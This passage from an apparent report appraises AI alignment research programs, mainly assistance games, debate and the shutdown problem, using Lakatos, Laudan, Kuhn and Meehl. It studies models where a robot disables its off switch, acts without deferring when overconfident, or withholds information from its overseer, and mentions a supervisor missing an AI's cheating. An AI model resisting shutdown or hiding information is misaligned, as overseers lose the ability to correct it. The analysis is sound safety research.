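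Limiting which rankings can occur can remove cycles. With three programs and three criteria, majority comparisons can't form a cycle if there are no ties and at least one program is never ranked last on any criterion. In the table, every program is last once. After the imagined experiment, logical induction is never last, and the majority order is logical induction, debate, incomplete preferences. Morreau's point is more useful to a judge with fixed programs and criteria than to a funder who has to publish a method before the applications arrive, because the funder can't easily tell in advance which rankings could occur.

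### When the sizes of scores mean something

Most scorecards show how far apart programs are as well as how they rank, as when a judge gives one program 5 for rigor and another 2. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Okasha showed that this extra information makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but only if the judge can also compare the sizes of these gaps across criteria.

The funder's two programs from the start of the discussion show why. Program A won by 14 to 13, although it scored only 2 for tractability and B scored 4. The funder could instead have labeled the five levels of tractability 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are still evenly spaced. With the same programs at the same levels, A's 2 would become a 3, B's 4 would become a 7, and B would win by 16 to 15. Choosing the labels is therefore another way of choosing the weights. The total is meaningful only if one step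 on one scale is worth as much as one step on another.

One way to make the scores comparable is to use the same grades for everything. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a solution of this kind to Okasha's problem. For the three programs in the circle, a judge might use grades from 0 ("none") to 4 ("excellent"):

- debate gets 3 for evidence, 3 for scope and 2 for simplicity, a total of 8
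- incomplete preferences get 2, 1 and 4, a total of 7
- logical induction gets 0, 4 and 3, a total of 7.

The grades agree with the earlier rankings, but debate now comes first. Logical induction would overtake debate only if scope counted more than twice as much as the other criteria. The judge still has to defend treating "excellent" scope as worth as much as "excellent" evidence, and should write down what each grade means before seeing the programs.

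Multiplying scores requires a different assumption, that every scale has a true zero and meaningful ratios. A judge can then compare percentage changes, such as 10% less scope for 15% more accuracy. Changing the units doesn't change the order. For example, measuring importance in lives instead of dollars multiplies every product by the same number, which is why the careful version of importance, tractability and neglectedness works. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't meet this assumption, since nobody can say whether a rigor of 4 is twice a rigor of 2. Okasha also doubted that fruitfulness could ever be more than a ranking.

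His clearest example of a method that uses the sizes of scores, and not just their order, is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5 for one theory and 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The first theory leads by 0.10 to 0.09. If the second theory's prior probability were 0.4 instead, it would lead by 0.12 to 0.10. The rankings on each criterion are the same in both cases, so a method that used only rankings would have to give the same answer both times.

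Stegenga (2015), in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, was not persuaded that adding information in this way works for choosing theories. Even if it does, many methods meet Arrow's conditions once the sizes of the scores mean something. As Okasha admitted, this supports Kuhn's view that there is no single correct method. Bayesians can at least argue for their way of combining two numbers, but nobody has a comparable argument for adding rigor to tractability.

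### The case for crude scores

Psychologists have nonetheless found that crude scorecards work surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared expert judgment with formulas that put every measurement on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

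| What people tried to predict | Judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data and tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

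Equal weights beat the average judge in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. (The 0.19 comes from only 23 students.) Dawes thought people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he described, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

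The exact weights often matter little because totals computed with different weights tend to agree. If two measurements are on a common scale and unrelated to each other, a total that counts the first double and a total that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80. Sometimes a judge can avoid weights almost entirely. When the Denver police were choosing a new bullet in the 1970s, all but eight of the candidates were inferior to some other bullet, considering both stopping power and the risk of harm. Any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. A funder can likewise begin by removing programs that a rival matches or beats on every criterion. In the table for the shutdown problem, this step would leave only the corrigibility transformation.

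The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later assessment of his work, found that his case for formulas had stood up extremely well. The studies could show that formulas did better only because they all had an outcome to check, such as grades or survival. Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, for instance in choosing students for their eventual professional success. That is a reasonable bet if the judge knows which measurements correlate with success, but the evidence for equal weights comes from cases with a known outcome.

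In alignment theory, it is hard to be sure even whether a higher score on a criterion should count for or against a program. More rigor is usually good, but a program can become more rigorous by moving to an easier problem. Further work on a neglected program may be especially valuable, or the program may be a dead end.

Totals computed with different weights also agree less when the criteria are negatively correlated. If two criteria have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two totals falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Rigor and closeness to real systems may well conflict this way, since it is easier to prove things about simple idealized agents. In that case the choice of weights could matter a great deal.

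In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), Meehl proposed finding the missing outcomes in history by studying past theories statistically to learn which features go with success. Alignment theory is too young for this. A fund could try it on older formal subjects such as cryptography, where programs from the 1980s have had time to succeed or fail, but it would still have to argue that the lessons apply to alignment theory.

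### Meehl's index

Meehl also tried to turn Lakatos's idea of progress into a number. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990), he argued that scientists should protect a theory from an apparent refutation only if it has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions that would be strange coincidences if the theory were badly wrong. A weather theory gains little support if it correctly predicts that it will rain sometime in April, more if it predicts which five days will be rainy, and much more if it predicts the rainfall on each.

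Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains the index that Meehl proposed:

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (distance of the result from the predicted range ÷ range of plausible results)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted range ÷ range of plausible results).

The earlier example of the supervisor who missed an AI system's cheating can serve as a test. Suppose the two researchers who explained the failure differently now predict how often the supervisor will miss all the cheating once checks increase to 20% of steps. The first predicts 4–8% of runs, and the second predicts 46–50%. A third researcher predicts only that the figure will be no higher than the old 50%. The supervisor then misses all the cheating in 10% of runs.

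The first researcher's prediction is 4 points wide and misses by 2. If any result from 0 to 100% was plausible, its index is 0.98 × 0.96, or about 0.94. The table gives all three scores for this range and for a range of 0 to 50%, which applies if the judge thinks more checks could only help.

| Prediction | Index if 0–100% was plausible | Index if 0–50% was plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
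| 46–50% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 50% or less | 0.50 | 0 |

The prediction with the best score was strictly false. Meehl intended this, because a narrow miss by a risky theory is more impressive than a safe success. But the prediction of 46–50% was badly wrong and still scored higher than the vague one that came true. The scores also depend heavily on the plausible range, which the judge has to choose. Meehl called the index rough and tentative. Its advantage over a 1–5 rating of "promise" is that a skeptic can see the range, the prediction and the result, and recalculate the score.

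To score a whole program, Meehl averaged the index over all its experiments and reported the number of experiments beside the average. Debate's main successes would score only 0.5 each, because the prediction that training debaters helps a judge more than training a lone adviser gives just a direction, which covers half of the possible results.

The index can measure even less in most alignment theorems. Logical induction allows any behavior over a finite time, so the predicted range covers every possible result, and both intolerance and the index are zero whatever happens. Many other theorems give a bound instead of a value. In one example of debate with random checks, the theory implied that the checks would catch a lie at least once in every 64 runs on average. Any rate from 1/64 to 1 agrees with that, so a successful prediction scores only 1/64, or about 0.016. A low score doesn't count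 against the proof, since a guarantee is supposed to cover many cases.

Researchers could get a riskier prediction from the earlier idea of planting errors for random checks to find. Suppose they plant errors in 17 of the 66 studies that an argument relies on, and people check one study at random in each trial. If people recognize every error they look at, they should find one in about 26% of trials. Allowing for chance, the result of 1,000 trials should fall between 23% and 29%. That prediction has an intolerance of 0.94. If the result were 15%, the index would still be about 0.86, although the checkers would have missed about two in five of the errors they looked at. That is a serious failure for a safety system, so a judge should report how far the result was from the prediction as well as the index.

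A high score would also not show which theory deserves the credit. In another 1990 paper, *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990), Meehl compared psychology with farming. If fertilized fields yield more corn, hardly anyone doubts that the fertilizer was responsible. But when a psychological theory correctly predicts a difference between two groups, a few colleagues could easily think of a dozen other explanations. Experiments on debate have the same problem, since any critic might make a judge harder to fool. To credit the theory that lies are harder to defend than the truth, researchers would need a prediction that holds only if the theory is true.

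## One program judged four ways: assistance games

Assistance games suit a complete appraisal because they have a ten-year record of theorems, published counterexamples and experiments with people. In an assistance game, an AI system pursues a person's goals while uncertain what they are. Researchers have used the idea to design more helpful assistants and to explain why a system might let people switch it off. The verdict depends heavily on which of these uses a judge considers.

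### What the program assumes

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a simple way to give a robot the right goals. The robot watches a person, works out which goals would explain the behavior and then pursues them. The paper identifies two flaws in this method. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Making coffee efficiently is also a poor way to teach, since a good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

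"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goals, which only the person knows. Both players know which goals are possible and how likely each one is, and the robot learns more about the person's goals by watching what the person does.

In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.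 The researchers proved that behaving like an expert working alone is not, in general, the best strategy, and they told designers to expect people to teach the robot.

A reconstruction of the program might look like this:

- **Original problem.** How can an autonomous system act on the values of the people around it?
- **Hard core.** The system's only aim is to get people what they want, and it starts out uncertain what that is. CHAI (2020), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, contrasted this with a "standard model" in which designers assume that they know the objective completely and correctly.
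- **Protective belt.** How rational people are, what each player can see, which goals are possible, and how to compute good strategies.
- **Rules of thumb.** Relax one assumption of the basic game and find out how the best strategies change.
- **Start date.** 2016. Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment and not as a player who might teach.
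- **Rivals.** Training systems on people's approval, training them to imitate people, and the designs for the shutdown problem.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses the model to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

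Suppose the action is worth +10 or −20 to the person, and the robot thinks these are equally likely.

- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The robot therefore waits for the person's decision, which gives it information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

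Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.5, which is still the best option. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only about 8.9, so it acts without asking. In this example, the robot stops deferring when that probability rises above 18/19, or about 95%. If the probability is below 2/11, or about 18%, the robot switches itself off without asking.

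Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this reasonable in some cases. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But they warned that designers have to get the robot's uncertainty right, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

### When the system's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if programmers make a mistake. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. With probability 10%, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, since both values are greater than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most anyone can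 gain is 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If engineers hard-code obedience, the person can get an average of 0.9, but the system may find a way to avoid any situation where the switch works. Carey found violations of all four of the shutdown problem's requirements about shutdown itself across his variations of the example. He concluded that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

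MIRI raised a second objection, that a system can refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until there is nothing more worth learning, and then act on what it has learned. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explained the objection and printed an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote both of the 2016 papers. In the example above, if the robot could disable its switch and find out for itself whether the action was good, it would expect 5, the same as from waiting for a perfect person and more than the 3.5 from waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in 2016 as a limitation of their model.

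This need not be a disaster if the robot learns the truth, but a robot that is sure of something false is dangerous. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good, but the action is really worth −20. If the person reached for the switch, the robot would attribute this mostly to human error. It would still be about 92% sure that the action is good, and would expect acting to be worth 7.5.

Russell replied that a system could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. He added that people would probably still do far better than they could unaided if the system's goal were only 0.1% off and they got 99.9% of the possible value. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead to a goal very far from human values, and that the system would not let anyone correct the rule. The post identified the crux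 as whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody could correct.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a "true utility function" for the system to estimate. There isn't one if some human values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought.

### When the person and the system know different things

The early papers also assumed that the person can see everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the person's operating system, but not both. The assistant knows which version its code works on, and the person knows which version is running. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely.

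| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. But the two do better if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result from old code is −1. That earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. So even with a perfectly rational person, the best assistant sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to stop it.

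Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. Deferring is always among the best policies if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Neither condition seems likely to hold for a system much more capable than its users.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that the best assistant must sometimes hide information from the person, even though it shares the person's goals exactly. It might do this to signal something more important, to find out what the person prefers, or to make the choice easier for someone who makes more mistakes with full information.

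### From small games to working assistants

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger ones solvable but acknowledged that alignment in the real world was still far off. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

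Laidlaw and colleagues set up a task in the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A standard learning method produced assistants that did almost nothing, because most of their early guesses were wrong and reduced their reward. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, learned separately to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and used these predictions to search for helpful moves.

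With simulated people, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with a system trained on people's approval, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

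In 2026 the work went in three directions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. It presents efficient methods that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

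Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that a robot can be impossible to correct even if its list of goals includes the right one. Suppose a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side, while for shape B, the side and the top work equally well. If the person places the block at the side, a robot that assumes people only work efficiently raises its probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 25%, the probability rises only to 40%, so the robot keeps building B, and no move by the person can stop it. A robot that expects people to teach avoids this, because someone who wanted B could have put the block on top.

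*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. Its assistant lists possible meanings of a request and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Language models played the users, so it is still unclear how well the method works with people.

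### Verdict by Lakatos's test

As a theory of helpful assistants, the program is progressive. A new consequence of the 2016 game was that people should teach instead of just demonstrating. The older method of watching experts had ruled this out by assumption. The theory also implies that a good assistant should treat one correction as evidence about the rest of the plan. AssistanceZero did this with real players, although Laidlaw and colleagues hadn't programmed it to. The household experiment is further support.

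The theory of shutdown has had no such success. The work on partial information is theoretically progressive, since few people would have expected that informing a person better could make an assistant defer less. The result is unwelcome to anyone who hoped the theory would guarantee safety, but it still meets Lakatos's criterion, which requires only that the predicted facts be new. However, neither the Minecraft nor the household experiment included an off switch that the assistant could disable, so this part of the theory remains untested.

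Russell's reply to MIRI is weaker by this standard. He requires that designers never rule out the right goal. This removes the counterexample, as excluding hollow solids does for Euler's formula, but it doesn't tell a designer how to meet the requirement. His remark about a goal that is 0.1% wrong could lead to something better if somebody proved how wrong a system's goal can be before the system does serious harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's result is a better kind of repair because it explains why some robots can't be corrected and what would change that.

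### Verdict by Laudan's balance

The table uses the requirements and weights from the shutdown problem. The first column of scores assumes that the system's model of the person is right and the person decides correctly. The second allows for the kind of error that Carey described.

| Problem | Weight | Model right | Model may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down when told | 3 | +3 | −3 |
| 2. Doesn't prevent shutdown | 3 | +3 | −3 |
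| 3. Doesn't cause shutdown | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Builds only agents that obey | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5. Otherwise pursues its goal | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Assumes people have one consistent set of goals | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Balance** | | **7** | **−7** |

The system acts on its evidence and maximizes expected value in the usual way, so it avoids the two conceptual problems of the shutdown designs. The second column is the fairer comparison with those designs, since some of them are meant to work even if the system has a bad goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same criticism. It points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to get people what they want, and that building one is a difficult open problem. On this view, assistance games do worse than all three designs, which scored −1, 0 and 11.

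A judge who sees the program as a theory of assistants should add other problems to the list. Researchers in the program have explained why people should teach, worked out when an assistant should ask a question, and helped people with plans drawn from an enormous range. These three solved problems have a weight of 2 each and add 6 points. Training on approval has produced general-purpose chatbots and assistance games have not, an anomaly that subtracts 2. The balances become 11 and −3.

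### Verdict by Kuhn's values

- **Accuracy** is good for building houses and household tasks but doubtful for the theory's picture of people, who are neither perfectly rational nor wrong at random.
- **Consistency** is good within decision theory. The proof that an assistant may hide information seems to contradict the principle that information never hurts a rational decision-maker. But Emmons and colleagues showed that some best policy, taken as a whole, never hides anything. The stronger conflict is with philosophers who deny that all human values have a common measure.
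- **Scope** is very wide, since the same model covers demonstrations, questions, corrections and off switches.
- **Simplicity** is high if it means few assumptions. It is low if it means easy computation.
- **Fruitfulness** is high in McMullin's sense, because researchers have changed almost every assumption outside the hard core and usually learned something new.

A judge who wants a good general theory of assistance would therefore rate the program highly. One who cares mainly about whether a very capable system will accept correction would rate it much lower, because that judge would give most weight to accuracy about people.

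*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, reaches a similarly mixed judgment, crediting the model with two important insights but finding that it leaves out important details. For example, the best strategy might be for the person to transmit the whole goal to the system, which doesn't help someone who can't write the goal down.

### Verdict by a published scorecard

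The Shallow Review's entry, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, describes the agenda's purpose and lists recent papers, but its tags don't amount to a judgment of the agenda's progress. Answering Hubinger's four questions gives a clearer judgment, though the answers below are this report's own.

Assistance games pass on outer alignment if the system's possible goals include the right one, because a system that played the game perfectly would then do what the person wants. They don't yet pass overall, because inner alignment is an open problem. Yudkowsky doubts that anybody knows how to train a neural network to have the right kind of uncertainty, and Russell answers that future systems may combine networks with parts that people program directly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant is a small step in that direction, because it keeps its list of possible meanings in words outside the network.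 It also needs no extra training, which helps with training competitiveness. Performance is competitive so far only on narrow tasks.

### The four programs side by side

All the verdicts in this table are new assessments that follow from the evidence already described. None is a published rating.

| Program | Lakatos's test | Laudan's balance | Kuhn's values | Hubinger's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
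| Assistance games | Progressive for assistants, untested for shutdown | 7 or −7 on the shutdown list | Wide scope and fruitful, but doubtful accuracy about people | Not passed: inner alignment is open |
| Debate | Progressive, but only the oldest version has experimental support | Positive: no rival has solved the main problems it leaves open | Fruitful, with mixed accuracy | Not passed: outer and inner alignment are open |
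| Shutdown problem | Theoretically progressive, with mixed results in trained agents | A large rise if the corrigibility transformation holds up, otherwise a small one | Precise but narrow, and some designs clash with theories of rational choice | A poor fit: most designs are additions to other proposals |
| Logical induction | Theoretically progressive, but no finite test can count against it | Positive: it has twelve of seventeen properties that people wanted | High for theory, low for practical use | Not applicable |

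All three philosophers' methods lead to the conclusion that each program has produced real theoretical results, and that assistance games have contributed more to the design of helpful assistants than to the safety of very capable systems.

The sharpest disagreement is over assistance games, which are "progressive" by Lakatos's criteria but score −7 by Laudan's. Most of it arises because the first verdict is on assistance games as a theory of assistants, and the second is on them as a solution to the shutdown problem. The verdict on debate similarly depends on whether its versions are judged together or separately.

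The gap between 7 and −7 comes from a factual dispute over how often real systems will have a wrong model that people can't correct. Researchers could investigate this by training an assistant like AssistanceZero only on houses, giving it an off switch that it can disable, and then asking people to build bridges. If the assistant still stopped when told, the first column would look more realistic. The verdict on the shutdown problem also depends on whether the transformation works as described.

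The judgment depends on the choice of problem too. Thorstad points out that Soares and colleagues originally wanted agents that also avoid deceiving people and repair a broken shutdown button, while Thornley's version concerns only pressing the button. By the broader standard, the designs have solved less of the problem.

The institute's adviser and the fund's adviser disagree about logical induction mostly because they weight the criteria differently. But Lakatos's and Laudan's verdicts on it differ because Lakatos required successful predictions about the world and Laudan didn't. Neither more evidence about logical induction nor agreement on the unit or the weights would remove this difference, so a judge has to decide which kind of success matters for the decision at hand.

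## Do judges who use these criteria agree?

One judge reached all the verdicts on the four programs, so they are no evidence that a second judge would agree. Political scientists, economists and neuroscientists have tried Lakatos's test on their own theories, and some have argued about the results in print. Other researchers have measured how often reviewers agree when using ordinary scorecards, which provides a baseline.

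### Realism in international relations

Realists explain world politics by states' competition for power and security. Kenneth Waltz gave realism its best-known modern form, neorealism, in 1979. States have no government above them to protect them, so when one becomes too strong, others tend to arm or form alliances against it. Waltz concluded that balances of power keep forming.

Many historical cases didn't seem to fit, and realists proposed new theories to deal with them. Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats, not just power. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that states sometimes tie themselves too closely to their allies, as in 1914, and sometimes leave the balancing to others, as in the 1930s. They said the choice depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Randall Schweller argued in 1994 that states often "bandwagon",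 or join the stronger side to share in its gains.

Realists thought that all this activity showed how fertile their approach was. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, called the work degenerating because the theory kept changing, its supporters would not say which version they would accept as a test of the whole, they kept adding assumptions to explain away flaws, and they had few strong findings. Chen (2003), in *現實主義典範的進步或退化*, a Chinese-language overview of the dispute, adds that the realist theories contradict one another, so at least one of them can fit whatever the evidence shows.

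When a strong state threatens a weaker neighbor, the neighbor might look for allies, as Waltz predicts, join the strong state, as Schweller predicts, or wait for others to act, as Christensen and Snyder predict. None of these outcomes would count against realism as a whole. But Christensen and Snyder's prediction depends on what leaders believe about attack and defense, and a historian could find that out before looking at what the leaders did. Their change to the theory is progressive if it passes that test, but just a patch if the leaders' beliefs can only be inferred from the outcome.

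Several people whose theories Vasquez had judged replied in the same issue of the journal, including Waltz, Schweller, Christensen, Snyder and Walt (1997, *The Progressive Power of Realism*). Elman and Elman (1997) also rejected the verdict in *Lakatos and Neorealism*. The table sorts the main disagreements by question.

| Question | Vasquez | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | One realist paradigm | Waltz: traditional and structural realists start from different assumptions. Walt: disagreement among realists is not decay |
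| What is in the core? | The balancing of power is a fair test of the program | Elman and Elman: the program is not the claim that states commonly choose to balance |
| Are the changes progress? | They explain away failures | Schweller: they refine Waltz's claim. Walt: Vasquez missed much of the relevant work |
| What counts against a theory? | Failed predictions | Waltz: explanation matters more than prediction, and the results of tests are always uncertain |
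| Is Lakatos's test any good? | Yes | Walt: historians and philosophers have largely rejected it. Elman and Elman: Vasquez misstated it, but more people should try it |

The disagreement about the core affected the verdict most. In 1994 the historian Paul Schroeder argued that European states mostly didn't balance. Elman and Elman accepted in a 1995 letter that this finding contradicted one of Waltz's predictions, and Vasquez cited the letter to support his verdict. Elman and Elman replied that Vasquez had confused the program with one proposition about foreign policy. Schroeder's evidence threatens the whole program if that proposition belongs to the core, but it is an ordinary anomaly if the proposition belongs to the protective belt, which realists may change. Nobody had written the core down before Schroeder published his evidence, so each side could choose the version that suited it.

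In his reply, Walt dismissed Lakatos's model as out of date but still called realist theory "progressive", so he must have been using some other standard of progress. Waltz also used a different standard from Vasquez. A program that explains a great deal but predicts little could meet Waltz's standard and fail Lakatos's test.

This dispute shows that trained scholars can apply the same test to the same papers and reach opposite verdicts, mostly because they did the first step differently. We can't infer from it how often judges agree in general, because journals organize such exchanges when people disagree, and most of these authors were defending their own work.

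Most international relations articles that cited Lakatos did not use his criteria to judge research. *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, a Chinese-language article on the misuse of Lakatos in the field, cites Elman and Elman's count of articles from 1971 to 1997. Of 100 articles that cited Lakatos on international relations or foreign policy, 84 mentioned him without discussing what his method involves. The other 16 discussed its advantages or used it to evaluate research.

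### Economics, including a theory made of theorems

Economists took up Lakatos earlier and more seriously. Spiro Latsis edited *Method and Appraisal in Economics* (1976), a collection of appraisals that followed a conference in Greece. He had already argued that the standard theory of the firm was degenerating.

In the same collection, Mark Blaug argued that Keynes's program had been progressive in the 1930s. His main example of a new fact was the multiplier, the claim that an extra dollar of public spending raises national income by more than a dollar. If people spend 75 cents of every extra dollar they receive, the simplest version of the theory gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4.

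Wade Hands objected in 1985 that this was the wrong reason to admire Keynes. Economists were impressed because Keynes explained lasting mass unemployment, which everybody already knew about. Unemployment was therefore not a new fact under Lakatos's original definition, and it was not one under Zahar's either, because it was the problem Keynes set out to solve. Blaug and Hands could agree that Keynes had made progress and still disagree about whether his work counted as progress under Lakatos's test.

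The closest precedent for alignment theory is general equilibrium theory, which economists use to study how prices in many markets depend on one another. Its most famous result, proved by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in 1954, is that under certain assumptions some set of prices balances supply and demand in every market at once. Like most results in alignment theory, it is a theorem about idealized agents.

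Roy Weintraub appraised general equilibrium theory in 1985. He listed six assumptions as its hard core, including that agents have preferences and that they do the best they can within their limits. He argued that proofs like Arrow and Debreu's had "hardened" the core by showing that its assumptions were consistent with each other. He thought critics were wrong to expect predictions from these proofs, because predictions should come from applied work in the protective belt, such as studies of demand. Weintraub judged the program progressive. Blaug thought that the theory had no empirical content and should not be called progressive.

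Both men admired Lakatos and judged the same theorems, but they disagreed about whether successful applied work earns credit for the abstract theory behind it. A judge of alignment theory has to make the same decision when an experiment on ordinary debates succeeds but doesn't use the newer theorems. A useful check is whether the applied researchers needed the theorem. If they could have made the same prediction without knowing that equilibrium prices exist, Arrow and Debreu get no credit for the success.

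Blaug and Neil de Marchi organized a second conference, on Capri in 1989, to see how the method had done, and published the papers in 1991 as *Appraising Economic Theories*. The mood surprised Blaug, who estimated that only 12 of the 37 participants wanted to give Lakatos another chance and that 5 of the 17 papers were clearly positive about the method. Economists had found it hard to agree on what was in a program's core, and Lakatos's demand for new facts seemed to leave out much of what they valued. Weintraub himself moved on to other ways of writing the history of economics.

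A defender of Lakatos could answer that economists disliked the test because their theories did badly on it, and that their dislike doesn't show the results were wrong. But this defense would be stronger if the economists who applied the test had agreed on the results.

### Neuroscience and theories of consciousness

The favorable verdict on neural network models of the brain came from people who build them. Doerig and colleagues describe a degenerating program as one that often lacks new theory and keeps confirming very similar ideas. They list uses of the models in vision, hearing, language, memory, the control of movement and several other areas. A supporter could count these as many separate successes, while a skeptic could say they repeat the finding that activity in a trained network resembles activity in some part of the brain. The definition leaves open how different two findings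 have to be to count as separate successes.

Doerig and colleagues also say that their case doesn't depend on accepting Lakatos. They think most philosophers share a weaker view, in which people judge a theory as a whole by its successes and by how well it guides experiments. That view is closer to Kuhn's, and it leaves even more to the judge's discretion.

Research on consciousness has a different problem, which is that judges may disagree about whether a prediction came true. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) describes the usual experiment. A theory takes data about a person's brain activity and predicts what the person is experiencing. The experimenter separately infers the experience from what the person says or does. If the theory predicts that the person sees a dog and she reports a cat, the theory has failed.

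If her brain were replaced with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, the experimenter would still infer a cat, but the theory's prediction might change. Integrated information theory, for example, measures consciousness by a number called Φ, which is above zero for some networks with feedback loops and zero for networks without them. Engineers can "unfold" a network with loops into one without loops that gives the same outputs, so the theory can treat the two differently even though their reports are identical.

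Kleiner and Hoel prove that if predictions and inferences are independent in this way, then for any theory of this type that makes even slightly informative predictions, there is a physical system that falsifies it. If a theory instead defines experience by what people report, nothing can falsify it. They conclude that researchers in the field may need to rethink testing.

The proof is about falsification, but Lakatos's test also requires people to agree on which predictions have succeeded. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they infer a system's goals from its behavior, because two systems can behave identically in every test and still have different goals.

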